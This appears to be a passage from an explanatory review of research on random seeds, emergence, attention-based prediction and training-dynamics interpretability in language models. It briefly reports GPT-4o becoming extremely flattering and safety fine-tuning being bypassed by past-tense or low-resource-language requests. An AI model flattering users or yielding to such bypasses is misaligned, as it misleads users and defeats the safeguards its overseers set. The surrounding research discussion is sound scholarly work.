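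The training data also contained statements that the model only had to repeat. These did not show how to form a question, but they determined which rule the model learned. In some of them, a clause interrupts the main clause, as "who doesn't sing" does above, a structure called centre embedding. Without any statements to repeat, none of 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule. When all the repeated statements had centre embedding, most runs favoured the hierarchical rule. Qin and colleagues reason that an interrupting clause separates a verb from its subject, so the model can no longer predict the verb by tracking neighbouring words, and a tree becomes the more efficient representation.

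Mixed data made the outcome depend on the seed. Some runs settled on one rule and ended with a test score of either 100% or 0%. Others swung between high and low test scores until training ended, even though their scores on ordinary questions stayed perfect.

Variety, measured as the number of distinct sentence structures among the centre-embedded statements, also mattered. With fewer than 5 structures, models memorised them and could not extend the rule to new ones. With 5 to 20, many runs oscillated, and with 50 or more they reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. So chance has most influence when the data are too varied for models to memorise but not varied enough for them to learn a general rule. These thresholds come from an artificial language of 72 words, so they are weak evidence of how much variety a real model needs.

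### The debate over emergence

A language model's overall loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers make the model larger, a pattern called a scaling law. Some specific abilities do not improve this way. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues described abilities that are absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones. On this view, a model must reach a certain size before it can learn such an ability.

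Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps are a "mirage" created by the scoring. Suppose a task counts as solved only if all ten digits of an answer are right. If successively larger models get each digit right 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% of the time, they get the whole answer right about 11%, 35%, 60% and 90% of the time, so steady progress on digits looks like a jump on the task. The jump should disappear under a continuous measure such as the loss, and it often does.

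*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026), with Saphra as last author, proposes a third explanation. Researchers usually train one model per size. If some seeds learn a skill and others fail, the scores at a given size have a bimodal distribution, and a single run gives a score from only one of the two clusters. The probability of success can then rise smoothly with size even though the scores from single runs jump.

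In the following invented example, a successful run scores 80% and a failed run scores 0%:

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 24% | 0% |
| 3 | 45% | 36% | 0% |
| 4 | 55% | 44% | 80% |
| 5 | 75% | 60% | 80% |

Between sizes 3 and 4, the success rate rises by only ten points, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 80%. Someone who trained one model of each size might see the jump there, earlier, or not at all.

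### Addition, multiple choice and grammar

To see whether real scores follow this pattern, Zhao and colleagues trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They changed the model size by varying either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer, and used 200 seeds for each size. At many sizes, the scores formed a high cluster and a low cluster. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average rose much more gradually. The researchers counted runs scoring above 20% as successes, and both the share of successful runs and their average score also rose much more gradually.

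The one real threshold was at three layers or two heads per layer, where highly successful runs first appeared, quite suddenly. Wei and colleagues are therefore right that a model can be too small for a skill, but the minimum size may be well below the size at which most runs succeed.

In a second task, models counted upwards from one number to another. As the researchers widened the models, average accuracy fell and then recovered. Only the chance of success dipped, while successful runs kept getting better. From the 250 seeds, the researchers could pick one whose scores rose almost in a straight line with size and another whose scores jumped. These cases are deliberately extreme, and a seed number has no common meaning across models of different sizes, but they show how misleading a curve from a single seed can be.

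Hundreds of full training runs would have cost too much for a larger language model, so the group started with Qwen2.5, an existing open model. They replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, then trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They repeated this with 80 seeds. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most copies of the version with 0.5 billion weights scored near 0% on the exam. At 10% of the data, the copies split into two clusters, one scoring near 0% and the other at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. When MMLU made up more than 20% of the data, every copy scored at about the guessing level or better.

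The skill that emerges here is mostly answering in the required format, because a model that names a valid option at random already gets 25%. The larger version, with 1.5 billion weights, learned the format consistently with 10% MMLU data. But it also trained for five passes through the data, compared with two for the smaller version, so its size may not be the only reason.

In the question-formation task, again with 80 seeds, the average score jumped from near 0% to about 80% once a tenth of the repeated statements favoured the hierarchical rule, but individual runs scored either 0% or 80 to 100%. When the data mostly favoured the hierarchical rule, three-layer models clustered around 70%. Most six-layer models reached 100%, but some fell to 0% because they had the capacity to apply the wrong rule consistently.

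The clusters also appear under continuous measures, which suggests that they don't come only from all-or-nothing scoring. For addition, Zhao and colleagues took the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, averaged it over all the problems, and still found clusters. This measure is still rather harsh because it counts only one token per answer, so the results with ordinary loss are more convincing. On MMLU at 10% and on question formation, ordinary loss also formed separate clusters, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001 for MMLU). The distribution of overall language-modelling loss across the runs had only one peak.

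This refutes the claim that every breakthrough is an artefact of scoring. It doesn't show how many of the abilities reported as emergent in large models depend on the seed, because nobody has trained dozens of those models from scratch. The Qwen experiment is a weak substitute because its 80 copies shared nearly all of their training history, which Saphra's research treats as important. Still, as the plain-language summary of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* warns, a single model is poor evidence of what models of its size can do.

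### Chance and attention in full training runs

Researchers who want to compare complete runs depend on public collections. MultiBERTs, which Saphra helped create, has 25 finished BERT models, with intermediate checkpoints for five of them. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which she also co-authored, added 45 runs to five existing ones from the Pythia family of models, which predict the next word. The combined set has ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with 154 checkpoints per run.

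*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these runs to follow up on Zhao and colleagues' work. In one test, a model was given a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and had to supply the missing one. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, but all ten runs did at both 160 million and 410 million weights. The skill appeared at very different times under different seeds, but earlier on average in larger models. The probability of the right answer typically jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

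To find the cause, the researchers took the last checkpoint before the jump and replaced the attention patterns of some of its heads with those from the first checkpoint after the jump. Doing this for 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. This suggests that the earlier checkpoint mainly lacked the right attention patterns, as in Gopalani and Hu's experiments on a toy task. But the researchers had picked those 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt, which makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is.

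They suspect that each head searches for a useful pattern independently, so a model with more heads has more chances to find one. That would explain why the success rate rises with size. The evidence comes from an artificial task in which each output depended on three of 16 input bits. Different seeds learned the outputs in different orders, and adding heads helped even when the total width of the network stayed fixed. Nobody has tested the idea by changing only the number of heads in a real language model.

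The main results also come from testing only one prompt per skill. When the researchers tried several versions of the copying task, a model often learned them at different times, and only seven of the ten largest models solved all of them. A clean split between models that have a skill and models that don't is easier to see with one prompt than with many.

### What stays the same across runs

Ordinary next-word prediction depends much less on the random seed. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five models of 124 million weights with different seeds and tracked their predictions for a million tokens of unseen text. A token's learning curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than to 99.93% of other tokens' curves. Even temporary setbacks often recurred at the same point. The curves of rare words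 varied more between runs than those of common words.

This is compatible with the clusters in Saphra's work, which appear mostly on inputs where the training data are consistent with more than one prediction. Chang and colleagues tested their models on the same kind of text they trained them on, where the data largely determine the best prediction.

The PolyPythias runs were also stable on average. Accuracy on standard tests differed little between seeds of the same size, and so did the grammatical and semantic information that researchers could extract from the models' internals. Individual answers were another matter. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa:

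κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement between runs, corrected for chance, settled at about 0.5. If two runs would agree on 25% of the questions by chance, this means they gave the same answer on about 62%. Models with nearly equal scores can therefore get quite different questions right.

Two of the 50 runs were outliers, seeds 3 and 4 of the model with 410 million weights. Their loss spiked during training and their accuracy dropped. Van der Wal and colleagues also summarised each checkpoint by statistics of its weights and sorted the checkpoints into five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order, but the two outliers left this path well before their scores fell. The method can't yet give a useful early warning, because a reliable forecast of the final score needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

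There is also evidence of stability inside the models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied circuits, the small sets of components that carry out a task. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, once the circuit for this task had formed, it worked in much the same way for the rest of training, although individual attention heads sometimes lost their role and others took over.

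Tigges and colleagues compared model sizes and checkpoints but had only one run per size, so they could not measure how often a seed fails to produce the circuit. Baherwani and colleagues report that at about the smallest of these sizes, most seeds produce models that lack the ability. Part of the disagreement may come from scoring, since Tigges and colleagues only checked whether a model preferred "Mary" to "John", while Baherwani and colleagues required "Mary" to be its first choice among all words.

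It is still unclear whether the starting weights or the order of the data matters more. According to Zhao and colleagues, Dodge and colleagues found in a 2020 study of fine-tuning that the two contribute equally. For full training, PolyPythias includes extra 160-million-weight runs meant to vary one and hold the other fixed. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares these runs and suggests that data order matters somewhat more. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the runs meant to have different starting weights actually have the same starting weights and data order. They differ from the original model only because the optimiser kept a trace of a different first update, so the comparison cannot show how much the starting weights matter.

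## Can this research predict what a model will do, or help change it?

Models that do equally well on familiar data can follow different rules on unfamiliar data, as the clusters across random seeds show. Anyone relying on such a model would want to know which rule it follows before giving it an input on which the rules disagree. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025, with Saphra as last author) tested whether a model's attention patterns on familiar data predict which rule it will follow.

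### Predicting a model's rule from its attention

The group trained 270 small Transformers to label strings of up to 40 brackets as valid or invalid. In the training data, every valid string was properly nested, such as "(())", and every invalid string had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "())". A model could therefore label all of the training data correctly either by counting brackets or by checking that they nest. The test strings had equal numbers of each bracket but were not properly nested, such as "())(", so a model would accept them if it counted brackets and reject them if it checked nesting.

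The models had one to three layers and differed in number of attention heads, weight decay and random seed. All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. 66 models accepted every test string, as a counting model would, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them. By Li and colleagues' own criterion, only 53% of the models settled on one of the two rules, though they conclude that a model either follows a rule or does not.

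Another 18 models, all with one layer and no weight decay, judged the test strings by the first bracket alone. They cannot have judged familiar strings this way, because it would often have failed. Many other one-layer models appeared to use the same rule earlier in training and then stop. The researchers suspect that the 18 models kept a circuit from that earlier phase and learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. They did not locate the circuit, but if they are right, a leftover from early training can strongly affect how a model handles unfamiliar inputs.

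To predict the rule, the researchers looked at the model's attention to each bracket when it gave its answer. A position counts as a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. In "())(", only the third bracket is a violation. The researchers called an attention head hierarchical if its attention cleanly separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

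Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the test strings, but about a third of the models that did so lacked this head. The group then tested a similar sign, a head that attends to the main clause's auxiliary verb, on 79 models trained to turn statements into questions. Of the models with this head, 76% mostly used the hierarchical rule. That is only about nine percentage points higher than the rate for all 79 models, which the reported figures imply was about 67%.

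Li and colleagues also tested their predictions for the bracket task on models they had set aside. The table shows how often each method ranked a random nesting model above a random model of another kind. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Information used | Training settings seen before | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
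| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When similar models were available for comparison, the training settings alone predicted the rule better than attention did. Looking inside the model helped only with new settings, and just six of those had enough variety to test.

### A sign that is not a cause

The researchers next made every head spread its attention evenly, which removes any pattern. Accuracy under the nesting rule fell in models whose heads had picked out violations in the test strings, but rose in models whose heads had picked out the other positions, even though these heads were just as good a sign that a model followed the rule. A head can therefore be such a sign and still reduce the model's accuracy under the rule. Geneticists use similar correlations when they link red hair to painkiller tolerance without assuming that the hair causes it.

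This result depends on sorting the heads by what they do on the test strings. When the researchers instead sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, the data a forecaster would have, removing the patterns tended to lower accuracy for both types. Some heads change roles between the two kinds of data. In the question-formation models, removing the pattern changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Li and colleagues call their bracket result a proof of existence, not a general rule.

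The same experiment supports the essay's doubts about editing finished models. Flattening attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and this drop correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on the test strings. A researcher who tested a head only on familiar data could easily conclude that it does nothing.

### Predicting failures from angles

In *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026), Lu, Zhang and colleagues, again with Saphra as last author, tried to predict which combinations of concepts a model will get wrong. A model represents a piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. Particular directions in this space correspond to concepts. Models appear to store more concepts than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, so some directions must lie close together.

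Suppose a model adds an arrow for "capital of Spain" to an arrow for "Spanish", each of length 1, and a later layer measures how far the sum reaches in each direction. If the arrows are at right angles, the layer measures 1 for both. If they are 30 degrees apart, it measures about 1.87 for both, because each arrow also reaches 0.87 along the other. The layer could still recover the right values by correcting for the overlap. Mathematicians have shown that this is possible even when there are far more concepts than dimensions, as long as few concepts are active at once and there is no noise. Lu and colleagues assume that real models correct imperfectly, and so make more mistakes when the relevant directions are close.

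Their compositional interference score is

CI = the largest value, over all directions i, of (1/n) × Σⱼ |cos(angle between i and j)|

where n is the number of directions involved and the sum includes i itself, whose cosine with itself is 1. For two concepts, the score is 0.5 at right angles and 1 when the directions coincide. At 80 degrees it is about 0.59, and at 30 degrees about 0.93, so the second pair should cause more errors.

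The researchers can calculate this without asking the model the combined question. For "birth year of the author of 1984", they give the model "author of 1984" and "birth year of George Orwell" separately and record its representation at the end of each. For a fact in Spanish, they use the English version and a set of directions prominent in Spanish text.

The procedure still requires some judgement and some known answers. Raw angles mostly reflect the prompt's format, so the researchers grouped similar prompts by looking at plots, then subtracted each group's average representation. They also chose which layer to measure by checking predictions against the known answers for a tenth of the data.

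They first trained 24 small models on SCAN, an artificial task that turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The correlation between a command's score and whether the model got it right ranged from −0.283 to +0.051. It was negative, as predicted, in 21 models, and the other three made almost no errors. All 24 models used the same random seed, which is odd for research from this group.

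The other tests used Llama-3.2-3B, an existing open model. For two-step ("multihop") questions whose separate steps the model could answer, the researchers grouped questions with similar scores and compared the groups' average accuracy, which gave a correlation of −0.855. For individual questions, the correlation was −0.210. When the researchers did not subtract averages, it became +0.178, the opposite sign from the one predicted. The score can therefore help a developer assemble a harder set of test questions, but it is a poor predictor of whether the model will answer any single question correctly.

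In tests of factual recall in ten languages, correlations for individual questions ranged from −0.081 (Chinese) to −0.288 (Dutch). Lu and colleagues also measured how well the score puts errors at the top of a ranking. For Dutch it achieved 0.42, compared with 0.22 for a random order, but for Korean it achieved only 0.77, compared with 0.71. When predicting accuracy on whole topics within a language, they report a strong correlation for most languages, but it was statistically significant only for Japanese, Russian and Korean.

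The Llama results all come from one finished model, without checkpoints or other training runs. The angles give some information about failures even when nobody knows how the angles arose, which counts against a strict reading of Saphra's remark to Quanta Magazine that prediction requires knowing why a model works as it does. Her essay's thesis holds up better as a claim about explanation, because the angles don't show why the model stored two concepts close together or how to separate them. The SCAN models offer a clue, since the angles between concepts were closer to right angles in models that had trained on a larger share of the possible commands.

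### From forecasts to decisions

In the position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, propose judging interpretability by whether it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, such as changing the training data or not trusting an answer. They ask how precisely a study specifies the action and how well anyone has tested it. They also want researchers to compare their methods with ordinary alternatives like prompting and fine-tuning, which often work better for steering a model.

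Orgad and colleagues' clearest example of influence on later models is the induction head. They say its discovery directly influenced the design of Mamba, one of the state-space models, an alternative to Transformers. Older state-space models had no equivalent mechanism for learning from context.

They also cite the bracket study as support for deployment decisions, such as passing a question to another system when the first is likely to fail. This gives the study too much credit, because Li and colleagues predicted the rules of toy classifiers and nobody has used the method to redirect a question. Lu and colleagues suggest collecting training data where interference is high, for example Russian text about notable deaths. They have not shown that doing so improves a model, or that their score is a better guide than something easier to compute, such as how rarely a fact appears in text.

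### The case against "fixing it in post"

Biderman and colleagues want developers to influence behaviour while a model is still training, rather than correct it afterwards. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which left the model's underlying bias intact. Safety fine-tuning can fail when a user puts a request in the past tense or in a language with little training data, and further fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken it.

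They propose three tests of whether researchers understand training, each harder than the one before:

- **Predict:** forecast a property of the model from its training setup, before the run finishes and ideally before it starts.
- **Intervene:** notice that a run is heading somewhere undesirable and redirect it.
- **Design:** choose the desired properties first, then construct a procedure that reliably produces them.

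Findings about attention heads or angles in a finished model don't count as predictions by this definition. The bracket study came closest with its forecast from depth, width and weight decay, but that forecast did no better than chance on new settings. Developers can already use scaling laws to forecast loss. It is harder to forecast which passages a model will memorise. Checkpoints from partway through training predict this better than smaller finished models do, but not well enough.

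Researchers can intervene in training in small experiments, such as the one that blocked syntactic attention in BERT, though that produced no lasting improvement. They have barely begun to design training so that a model behaves in a chosen way. If a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession as often as they appear in US labour statistics, matching that share in the training images is not enough, and nobody knows what would be enough.

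Biderman and colleagues add that even passing all three tests would not prove understanding. A fitted curve can predict a property without explaining it, and a long enough search can find a recipe that works for unknown reasons.

### Four objections

Biderman and colleagues respond to four opposing views, the oldest of which is that engineering is enough. In December 2017, the researcher Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy in a conference talk, and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, objected the next day. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions have nearly always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because similar scepticism had led researchers to ignore effective neural networks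 in the 1980s (Synced, 2017).

Biderman and colleagues accept that engineering works, but reply that without theory nobody can anticipate failures or know whether a fix will carry over to a larger model. Their argument works against people who think theory is unnecessary, but not against LeCun, who calls understanding "a good thing" and disputes only that practice should wait for it. The example of flight that Biderman and colleagues use fits LeCun's view, since the Wright brothers flew before a full theory of aerodynamics existed.

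A second group doubts that a useful theory is possible. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) point out that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, and doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour into an explanation short enough for a person to understand. If someone could, the model could presumably be much smaller. A short explanation would also leave out the unusual cases, where the risks often lie. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent may be to run it.

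Biderman and colleagues reply that a theory can be approximate and still useful, as in thermodynamics and genetics. Simon and colleagues offer a practical example. Theorists worked out how the best step size for training should change as a network gets wider, so developers can now tune it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. This shows that theory can be useful, which the sceptics do not entirely deny. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying large-scale patterns, as meteorologists do, and *The limited upside of interpretability* accepts that coarse models might predict behaviour in new conditions. But the reply does not resolve the sceptics' worry about unusual cases. Simon and colleagues themselves warn that most large-scale measurements of networks follow no simple law, and predicting the best step size is very different from predicting the rare inputs on which a model might do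 harm.

Biderman and colleagues describe another view, that the research should be handed to AI. On this view, AI systems could generate hypotheses, run experiments and find patterns that people cannot see, and people would not need to understand the results as long as the models improved. Biderman and colleagues answer that this confuses optimisation with understanding, and would produce better models whose failures remain unexplained.

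This is their weakest reply, because it assumes that automated research would aim only at better models. People could also ask AI systems for theories of training and judge those theories by the same three tests. Automation might even suit this field, which depends on many repetitive training runs. The reply is still a good answer to anyone who would give up on human understanding altogether, since people who cannot follow the research have little basis for deciding when to trust it.

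The last objection is that safety work cannot wait until researchers understand models in detail. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in an AI Frontiers essay that developers can set safety goals and adjust a model's internal representations directly, without knowing its detailed mechanisms. Some of the best evidence for this pragmatic approach comes from a defender of interpretability. Potts (2025) concedes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that safety gains so far have come mostly from testing behaviour, adjusting training by trial and error, and building robust software. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed from its answers, and the company fixed it by changing its post-training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knows, OpenAI did not use circuit analysis.

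Biderman and colleagues agree that quick fixes are often necessary and want to supplement them. This is reasonable, and their examples show that such fixes can be fragile. But they go too far in calling many recurring safety failures "a direct result" of the habit of fixing models after training. To show that, someone would have to train a comparable model differently from the start and find that it fails less.

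### Who can study the largest models?

Much of this research depends on checkpoints and repeated runs, which companies seldom share for large models. Saphra told Quanta that repeated runs matter because small events early in training can push a model in a direction it never recovers from. Repeated runs also help researchers connect structure to behaviour, because if the two go together across many random starts, with everything else held fixed, they are probably linked. According to a listener's notes on her podcast interview, *The Information Bottleneck* (2026), Saphra said that nobody trains a leading model 50 times, so the variation between runs at that scale is essentially unknown.

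Lu and colleagues' method avoids part of this problem because it needs only one finished model, but it requires access to that model's internals. Orgad and colleagues note that worries about the most powerful models motivate much interpretability research, yet companies often keep those models closed. Developers could study their own checkpoints or let outside researchers do so under supervision. Repeated runs are harder to supply because they are expensive, and small models are an imperfect substitute. Li and colleagues expect random variation and individual attention heads to matter less in larger models, so signs that work in a small model may be harder to find in a large one.
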